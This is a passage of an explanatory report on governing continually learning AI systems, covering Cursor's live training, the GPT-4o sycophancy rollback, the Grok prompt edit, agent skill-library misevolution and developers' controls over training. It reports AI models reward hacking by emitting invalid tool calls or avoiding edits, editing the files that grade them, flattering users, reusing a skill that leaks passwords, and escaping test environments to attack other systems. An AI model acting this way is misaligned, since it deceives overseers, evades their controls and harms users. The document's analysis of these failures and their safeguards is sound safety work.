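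In each live cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version of the model. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all of the model's weights, and runs its test suites before deploying the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

One of those suites is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, against 7 to 10 for two common public benchmarks, and the requests are shorter and vaguer. Cursor also tests behavior, such as whether the model refrains from editing code when the user has only asked a question. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether these behavior tests are among the suites that each live-trained version must pass. CursorBench is probably a better check on Composer than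 the public benchmarks, but its tasks all come from one software company, so a regression in work that Cursor's engineers rarely do could go undetected.

Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5. The model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. They do not give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error. The first two measures are probably close to what Cursor rewards in training. Cursor's interviewees would not describe the reward to Sequoia Capital, so outsiders cannot tell how much the test shows beyond the training score. A count of bugs found in the code a month later would be more independent of the reward.

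Composer belongs in the regime of updates that pass an automatic test, and it remains unclear whether its updates count as governed.

### Two reward hacks

In reward hacking, training raises a model's reward through behavior its designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer in which the model could avoid a bad reward by not attempting the work.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands Composer uses to read files or run terminal commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. A discarded example contributes nothing to the policy gradient, just like an example with a reward of zero. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. Attempts with valid calls then earn −0.4 on average, so training makes them less likely. The probability of an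 invalid call stays the same or rises, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating examples with invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the problem.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore encouraged it to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so it could not penalize them all. Tab's reward limits this kind of avoidance, because showing nothing means giving up a positive expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward kept the incentive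 to avoid edits from reversing, though Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk further. Without intervention, the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, raising it must produce a better model.

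A user's reaction can correct a fault only if the user notices the fault and the reaction lowers the reward. Users presumably noticed when a broken tool call left their task unfinished, but Cursor's software discarded those examples. A single clarifying question looks reasonable, so a user who received one had little reason to think anything was wrong. The problem was visible only in the editing rate across many users, which Cursor employees were monitoring.

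Some faults appear long after users give their feedback, which typically comes within an hour of an edit. If a security flaw goes undiscovered for six months, a measure of how long edits persist will count the flawed edit as a success. Training could even make such faults more common. If 10% of a model's edits were faulty, and users caught them all, they would reject 10% of its edits. If another version made as many mistakes but half its faults were hidden from users, they would reject only 5%, and that version would earn a higher reward.

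Cursor has a point about simulation, because artificial tasks allow kinds of cheating that most real work does not. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training tasks that Cursor made by deleting features from working projects and asking the model to rebuild them. In one case the model recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. When a user asks for a new feature, there is usually no finished version for the model to recover. But Cursor found these cheats with automated monitoring tools, and monitoring during training also showed that Composer 2 was filling code comments with long chains of reasoning. Whenever Cursor explains how it detected a problem, it credits monitoring rather than user complaints.

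It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. The post on Composer 2.5 does not mention live training. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor's announcement (2026) is mostly about access to more computing power. Cassano expected the interval between versions to grow eventually, because feedback on longer tasks takes longer to arrive. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result. Slower cycles would also leave more time to examine each version.

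### An experiment with a simulated user

Companies that train models on real user reactions rarely publish enough to show whether the models do better work or are just better at pleasing users. RLinf shares more about its reproduction of the Tab method, and compares a model's results on the same test before and after training. The team modified an open-source editor plugin to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection when the user did something else or waited ten seconds. Because it had too few real users, the team instead used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score each suggestion from 0 to 10.

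The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, on about 3,000 Python examples and kept 1,000 for testing. As with live users, the method learned from one response per request. It also limited the size of each update, and the team kept the learning rate low so that the model would not lose existing abilities. The average test score rose from 4.532 to 6.897. A model from the same family with more than 20 times as many weights scored 6.545 without this training.

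This shows how far a small model can move toward a judge's preferences. It is much weaker evidence that the model writes better code, because the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the test score, and the team did not report running the code. The model may have learned to write more useful code, code that looks good to DeepSeek-V3.1, or some of each. Running every suggestion against hidden software tests would help separate these explanations. For live use, the team planned to compare acceptance rates in an A/B test and deploy the new model if its rate was higher. A higher rate would leave the same ambiguity, because users might accept code that is more useful or code that just looks good to them.

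### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this ambiguity in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

Unlike Tab, GPT-4o changed only occasionally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one candidate. Staff run the candidate through test sets that cover mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, and experts spend time talking to it. Safety tests, which mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, can block the release. Finally, a small number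 of users try the candidate in an A/B test.

The April candidate included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A sum with two rewards shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Let a candid answer score 0.9 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, and let a flattering answer score 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds the main reward to $w$ times the approval score, the candid answer leads by

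$$(0.9+0.6w)-(0.6+0.9w)=0.3(1-w).$$

Suppose $w$ starts at 0.4 and two changes each raise it by 0.4. Either change alone brings $w$ to 0.8, and the candid answer still earns the higher reward. Both together bring it to 1.2, and training favors flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its rewards or their weights, but they show how each change could pass a separate test. OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the interaction does not explain why the review missed the problem.

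The new model generally did well on the test sets, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed that risk for some time. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and training had just begun to reward thumbs ratings. A good result therefore showed mainly that training had made the model more pleasing. A larger test would have measured the same thing more precisely. Akhtyamov's simulation of credit compliance had a similar weakness when its gate tested changes only against the visible errors that had prompted them.

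Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because OpenAI had kept a usable older version, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

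The update falls under release-by-release authorization because people reviewed the candidate on several kinds of evidence and could have rejected it. It was governed more strictly than either Cursor product appears to be, but it still went wrong because the evidence reviewers relied on most came from the same source as the new reward.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but not with harmful advice that they remain happy with. In the fuller account published on May 2, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its review, offer some candidates to volunteers before release, and announce even minor updates with their known limitations. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability and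 personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative or A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The account does not specify how serious such doubts must be, or who decides when testers disagree.

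## Agents that change through memory, skills and prompts

OpenAI first addressed GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing its system prompt, which changed the model's behavior without retraining. An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can change in a similar way after every task it completes.

This is possible because a model's output depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. An agent's text includes standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, memories of earlier work, and skills, which are saved procedures or pieces of code for a recurring job. Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the library of saved entries at time $t$, and let $r(q,\mathcal{L}_t)$ be the entries that the software retrieves for task $q$. The agent takes action $a$ with the probability on the left, and the library then changes as on the right:

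$$\pi_\theta\big(a\mid q,\,r(q,\mathcal{L}_t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{t+1}=\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{L}_t,\tau_t).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of what the agent did, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the method that turns such records into new or revised entries. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but the agent can act differently on the same task next week because the software retrieves different text.

### One skill, from a task to a later action

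In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when programmers take certain steps with their code. The hook should send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team address, and the user asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. The agent does so. A skill-writing method then extracts from the session record a reusable procedure for hooks that synchronize settings and stores it in the skill library.

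Many tasks later, the agent gets a request in a new session for only the standard Git hooks on a fresh copy of the project. The software retrieves the saved skill, and the agent follows it, writing a hook that sends the private settings to an outside address. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

A gate could be placed at three points in this sequence. Before the skill enters the library, a gate could check its text and the session it came from, though nobody yet knows which tasks will use it. At retrieval, a gate could compare the skill with the new request, which does not mention sending files anywhere. Just before the action, a gate could detect that private settings are about to leave the machine. The first check runs only once per skill, while the later checks run each time the skill is used but can use more information about what it will do.

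### How products handle what they save

Zhou and colleagues catalogued 14 coding products as of September 2026. Thirteen save memories, skills or similar material for later use. Three allow lasting changes to the software that organizes the agent's work, such as the rules for delegating tasks. None documents a way to update a model's weights from a customer's own code. Zhou and colleagues treat a provider's training of its models as separate from what a product retains for a particular project, so Cursor's training of Composer is consistent with this finding.

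The products differ in what happens between saving an entry and using it. The right-hand column lists the controls that Zhou and colleagues describe, and vendors may offer others.

| Product | What it keeps | Control before or after reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Proposed memory changes and draft skills | Holds them for review before adoption |
| GitHub Copilot | Facts about a code repository | Attaches a source to each fact and checks it against the current branch |
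| Prime Agent | Prompts, skills, memory and sub-agent definitions | Records revisions for rollback |
| Letta Code | Memory and skills | Keeps versions of skills |
| Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Augment, OpenClaw | Repository facts, preferences or workspace context | None described |
| Devin, Hermes, Replit Agent | Knowledge, playbooks or skills from past work | None described |

Gemini CLI's review step counts as authorizing each update, provided that a person does the review. It works only if the reviewer recognizes a bad entry. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer. The average was 3.94 in one set of runs on the agent OpenClaw, so a busy programmer might well approve such steps.

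Copilot automatically checks whether a memory still matches the code. This check should catch a memory that names a deleted function. But if the leaking hook were already part of the project, a memory saying that the project uses it would be accurate and would probably pass.

Success on the original task is also weak evidence that a skill is safe, since a hook that leaks passwords can work exactly as its author intended. Yet research systems mostly use this evidence. Zhou and colleagues examined 108 methods for improving coding agents and found that 99 used execution outcomes, such as test results, to build or select updates, while only 5 used human judgments.

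Products usually store memories and skills as files or records, so people can inspect and delete single entries. However, deleting a harmful entry may not undo the damage it caused. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. A dependable rollback therefore needs a record of which entries derive from which, or a snapshot of the whole library from before the bad entry was added.

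### Experiments on misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and saved summaries of useful strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the saved strategies in its context.

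The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The share of requests on which it succeeded in doing harm rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests in the second condition ended in neither a refusal nor a success, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in usable harmful code. Some of the change may also come from filling the context with text about solving coding problems, regardless of the lessons in that text.

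In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would copy a habit that had earned good feedback but did not suit the present case. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In a medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, this figure measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often such patterns arise in real use.

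Changing an agent's tools also created security risks. Shao and colleagues report that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

Mao and colleagues designed their experiment to find where in the sequence the harm arises. They wrote 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, the first 18 tasks alternated between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change in behavior had to come through the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all using the same underlying model.

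Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and did harm there in 15. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% of tasks to 1.5%. In two combinations that they studied more closely, three malicious tasks were enough to raise harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. Skill-writing also made agents better at harmless tasks during learning in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would often have approved it.

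These results may be compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, whose agent became less safe after ordinary programming work. Shao and colleagues tested whether their agent would still refuse harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would do harm without being asked. Ordinary experience could weaken an agent's refusals without teaching it to leak passwords.

Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy, SafeEvolve, which checks skills when they are written and when they are retrieved. When a method proposes a skill, one program estimates the skill's risk and marks unsafe passages. A second program may delete or narrow those passages but may not add text. If the repair fails, the original skill still enters the library with its risk estimate attached. At retrieval, the software favors useful, low-risk skills and retires those that keep appearing in tasks that end in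 harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the repaired skill still works on a small set of harmless tasks.

The comparison also included a version that tracked only usefulness and SecureClaw, which hardens an OpenClaw installation with fixed rules. Each setting covered two skill-writing methods with 75 final tasks per method, so the reported percentages are out of 150.

| Setting | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the task |
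|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53 | 32 | 80 |
| Usefulness signals only | 46 | 12 | 108 |
| SecureClaw | 37 | 7 | 90 |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 8 | 78 |

SafeEvolve greatly reduced the retrieval of unsafe skills, but it also removed steps that later tasks needed, and completed tasks fell from 80 to 61. SecureClaw left far more unsafe skills in circulation than SafeEvolve but allowed only one more harmful outcome, and the agent completed 29 more tasks. A difference of one harmful outcome in 150 could easily be chance. Still, the comparison suggests that limiting what an agent may do can prevent harm about as well as cleaning up what it has learned, and may interfere less with useful work.

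### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

A company can also change an agent's instructions directly, and one edit can reach every user at once. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. xAI said the edit had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

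The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the review measures could stop a bad prompt before it reached users. After a change, publication lets outsiders spot a suspicious instruction, and monitoring shortens the time it stays in use.

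GPT-4o's reviewers examined the faulty update and misjudged it. At xAI, a new prompt bypassed review because a person could put it into service without it. Better review criteria would not have prevented this. The software that loads the prompt would have needed to reject any version without a recorded approval.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), which describes governance software from the company Veldt Labs, uses the term "definition drift" for this kind of change, in which someone edits an approved agent's prompt, model or tools without triggering a new review. The software detects drift by comparing a hash of the agent's current definition with a hash of the approved one. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. This comparison works well for a prompt that should stay the same between reviews, but a hash of an agent's whole memory would be much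 less useful because it would change after almost every task.

### Free learning under fixed authority

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by hashing only what should stay constant. An operator writes a commitment that states the agent's purpose, what it must never do, and the most authority it may have. The system recomputes the hash of this commitment every time the agent starts, and outsiders can do the same. Memory, weights, skills and tool versions are not part of the commitment, so they can change without affecting the hash.

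The commitment takes effect through a gate in front of every action. A program called the verifier estimates the action's effects, such as editing ordinary code, changing a test or reading a password. If $P$ is the set of effects that the operator permits and $\widehat{E}(a)$ is the set that the verifier expects from action $a$, the gate lets the action through only when

$$\widehat{E}(a)\subseteq P.$$

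The gate ignores the agent's own description of an action, so it treats an edit to a test file as a change to a test even if the agent labels it "update value". The verifier also has to treat combinations of effects as separate effects, because an operator may permit an agent to read a secret and to use the network, but not to send the secret over the network. To add anything to $P$, the operator must sign a new commitment, which changes the hash. The system can tighten its limits without a signature.

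Qin and colleagues prove that, over $n$ checks,

$$\Pr[\text{some executed action has an effect outside }P]\;\le\;\delta_A(n)+\delta_{\text{impl}}+\delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The terms on the right are the probabilities that the verifier wrongly passes an action, that an action bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes a different commitment or forges a signature. The proof assumes that the agent's learned parts cannot write to the commitment, the signatures or the gate. Learning then affects only which actions the agent proposes, so the bound holds however badly it learns.

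The verifier's term can still be large. If the verifier had a one-in-a-million chance of error on each check, the bound over 100,000 checks would be about 10%. Because learning changes the agent's proposals, an error rate measured on its early actions might not hold for later ones, so the theorem needs a limit on the error rate that covers anything the agent may come to propose. Qin and colleagues say that nobody has such a verifier for fully open-ended actions, and that the problem is undecidable in general.

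Two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, attempted programming tasks with and without the gate. Each task had a failing check, and the models were repeatedly told that it was still failing. Without the gate, Mistral edited the file that graded it in 27% of runs and Qwen did so in 31%. On its hardest task, each model edited the file in all 12 runs. None of these edits produced a pass. With the gate, no forbidden edit took effect. On one task, Qwen found the legitimate fix in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither model found a real fix with or without the gate.

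The zero follows from the design, since the verifier itself defines which edits are forbidden, so a separate test matters more. In that test, the researchers made 32 attempts to disguise forbidden actions. A filter based on names let 75% of them through, while the strongest verifier, which also monitors execution, let none through. Even if the attempts were a random sample of possible disguises, zero in 32 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

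A further experiment tested whether an agent could learn its limits from being refused. After a series of refusals, each model wrote a general rule for itself and consulted it on new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to 0% for Mistral, from 43% to 26% for Qwen, and from 55% to 43% for a third model, Phi-3.5. Each model had only seven new tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. A control rule, written from records that paired the refusals with the wrong reasons, worked equally well for Mistral and better for the other two. The models had apparently become more cautious about certain kinds of action without learning the operator's specific rule.

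The guarantee limits the agent to permitted effects but leaves it to choose among them. A suitable commitment would stop the leaking Git hook, because sending private settings to an outside address would not be in $P$. It would not stop the medical agent from telling a gunshot victim to breathe deeply, since giving advice is its job. Shao and colleagues also describe a customer service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody requested, because refunds have earned good feedback. If the operator permits refunds of up to $50, the gate will approve a thousand unnecessary ones, at a total cost of up to $50,000.

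*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to robots and sorts changes by whether they need a signature. The system logs changes within the commitment and lets them proceed. A robot may learn that a glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower, but it may not turn this into a general rule to override grip limits whenever it is uncertain. A new skill declares the kinds of effect it needs and enters the library automatically if the commitment allows them all. Moving the agent to a new body or switching to another model supplier always requires a signature.

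The design therefore governs an agent's authority more fully than its learning, because a new memory can take effect without anyone showing that it is true or that it improves the agent. In return, the agent adapts quickly, which could be valuable. Qin and colleagues cite ASPIRE, an NVIDIA robot system that writes its own skills and keeps those that pass its tests. ASPIRE raised success on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%.

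### Rederiving authority after learning

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* takes more account of what an agent has learned. It also starts from a ceiling that the agent cannot raise, but the agent's actual authority may be lower and depends on current evidence:

$$A_{\text{eff}}=F(\text{ceiling},\ \text{state},\ \text{evidence},\ \text{claims},\ \text{policy})\;\preceq\;\text{ceiling}.$$

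The function $F$ uses only evidence that is valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the agent and its circumstances still match the conditions under which it was collected. This evidence supports claims, such as that the agent trades reliably, and the policy determines how much authority those claims justify. The sign $\preceq$ means the result is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect.

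Suppose an evaluation supports letting version 17 of a trading agent place orders of up to $10,000. The agent then saves a skill that changes how it sizes orders, which makes it version 18. The evaluation is still accurate for version 17, but it may not apply to version 18. The policy could restrict the agent to making recommendations until someone tests it again, or let it keep only the powers that the new skill does not affect, such as market analysis. If the original evaluation explicitly covered changes of this kind, the policy could leave all of the agent's powers in place.

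An approved order may still be waiting in a queue when the agent's authority shrinks. The design therefore numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approval. If an order was approved under state 41 and the agent's authority has since shrunk, the system is in state 42 and rejects the order. The agent can request approval again under the new limits.

In *Governed Individuation*, by contrast, the refund agent would keep its permission no matter how its memory changed. Rederivation could suspend that permission when new memories made the old evaluation inapplicable, and restore it after a successful retest. Retesting addresses poor judgment within the agent's limits, but only if it includes cases where the agent should not give a refund. The two designs are compatible, since an operator could set the agent's maximum permissions with a signed commitment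 and use evidence to decide how much of that authority the agent may use.

The evidence for rederivation is thinner. The proposal comes with a trading prototype, which ran through prepared scenarios with a simulated broker. It reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, left authority as it was when a change was irrelevant, and rejected outdated orders. The results show that the mechanism can work as software in one domain. The proposal includes no claim that the mechanism prevents harmful behavior in general.

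The proposal also relies on people to declare in advance which evidence depends on which parts of the system. If nobody has recorded that an evaluation depends on the skill library, a dangerous new skill will not trigger a review. The proposal leaves how to detect such unknown dependencies as an open problem.

Retesting could also cancel much of the benefit of learning. If an agent saved 50 entries a day and each required a one-hour evaluation, the tests would take 50 hours a day. Operators would need evidence that covers whole classes of entries, such as notes about file locations, in advance. They could then reserve individual tests for changes that affect money, private data or access. This would be a change envelope for memory, and someone would have to show that every note in an approved class is as harmless as the ones tested.

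## How frontier developers control changes to model weights

An agent can save a new skill after every task, but the weights of the general-purpose model behind it usually stay the same until the developer releases another version. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that keeping the weights fixed protects the model. If every reaction changed them, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget much of its original training.

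Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. This still appears to be true in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes models moving from research to employee use and then to public use, with a safety review before each step. It also says that frontier training should happen without live internet access, which would rule out training the copy that answers the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise describes separate training runs on tasks that staff prepare in advance. These accounts cover only two companies, but a major launch of a self-updating model would be hard to miss.

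Developers and their customers can still change a released model with little computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The change is lasting, but it happens only when someone decides to train the model.

### A module that learns while it reads

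Titans, an architecture that Google Research published in December 2024, removes that decision. It runs a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module's weights change as the system reads. For each piece of text, the system computes a key $k$ and a value $v$. The module $M$ should output the value when it receives the key. In simplified form, each piece of text changes its weights as follows:

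$$M\leftarrow(1-\alpha)M-\theta\,\nabla_M\lVert M(k)-v\rVert^2$$

The last term is the gradient of the module's error, so surprising text changes the module more than familiar text does. The step size is $\theta$, and $\alpha$ makes old content fade. Suppose the module multiplies the key by a single weight, which starts at 0. Let the key and value both be 1, with $\theta=0.25$ and no fading. The first encounter with this pair moves the weight to 0.5. The second moves it only to 0.75, because the error has halved.

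This counts as an update if the operator keeps the module's changes after a conversation instead of resetting it. The user then has a personal version of the system that nobody has tested. Rollback is still easy, because the core is frozen and resetting the module removes everything it has learned.

Developers still freeze model weights, despite Titans and similar methods. The publication Transformer describes the models used in continual-learning research as far smaller than any a company would release to consumers. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily during 2026.

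### What triggers new safety tests

If the weights stay frozen between releases, a developer can test each version before releasing it, but it has to decide which versions need a full round of safety tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its requirements on three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a system reaches the High level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a system reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

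Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025). OpenAI has since added other checks. Its *AI policy window* describes a mandatory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before wider use inside the company. An aligned model behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight.

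Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company promises a Risk Report every three to six months and publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite defends moving away from the impression that Anthropic would pause regardless of what its competitors did. At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an "alert threshold" for dangerous capability, internal councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

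Companies also test between these points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that evaluations typically took place during training and before and after deployment. But when a small update leaves a model's name and capability level unchanged, the amount of testing depends largely on whether the company expects the update to matter. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did not involve any of OpenAI's three tracked capabilities, so a capability threshold would not have caught it.

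California's SB 53 leaves a similar judgment to developers. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and requires developers to publish a report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and the law sets no numerical test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by SB 53 and to those with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. It mainly concerns models already in use outside the company, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

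Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This test does not cover OpenAI's updates to its own models.

### Many small updates

Suppose a company adapts a model that took $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train, so the one-third threshold is $10^{25}$. It fine-tunes the model every month for a year, using $10^{24}$ operations each time. Each update uses 3.3% as much compute as the original training, but the twelve together use $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations, or 40%. The company would cross the threshold in the eleventh month if a regulator added the updates up, but it would never take on a provider's duties if the regulator assessed each one separately.

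OpenAI's first framework handled this better in principle. According to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. If each update increases effective compute by 8%, the tenth brings the total to $1.08^{10}\approx2.16$ times the starting amount and triggers a test. As with OmniPilot's error allowance, this works only if the company measures from a fixed earlier version, here the last one it tested.

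Even an accurate count of compute would miss some important changes. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that models acquired in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from the text they are given, within a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risks could plausibly change within a threefold increase or less. Behavior can change even faster. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because of what the model had learned in that time.

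### Approving what a model trains on

Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The habit had spread from training tasks that did mention a reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic restored a version from before the behavior appeared, changed the training tasks and continued training.

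A developer can catch such problems by checking the weights at intervals, and it can also check the environments used to train them. In reinforcement learning, an environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use and the method for scoring its work. By the spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

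In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, wrote a specification for rewards and environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before being used in another run. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. The certification limits which environments can be used to train candidate updates, but it is not an approval of the resulting weights. It also depends on the reviewers, some of whom wrongly dismissed automated warnings and left faulty environments in training.

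To test the effect of faulty training environments, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehavior, but it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do among thousands of sound ones, because the experiment deliberately concentrated them.

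In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. The company then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier to detect models that probe or escape their test environment, and adapted it for training so that models would not learn to evade it. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an improved classifier. Anthropic did not say who decides when an environment has met these requirements.

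### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its models escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the halt on August 18. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained and tested smaller models to check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment.

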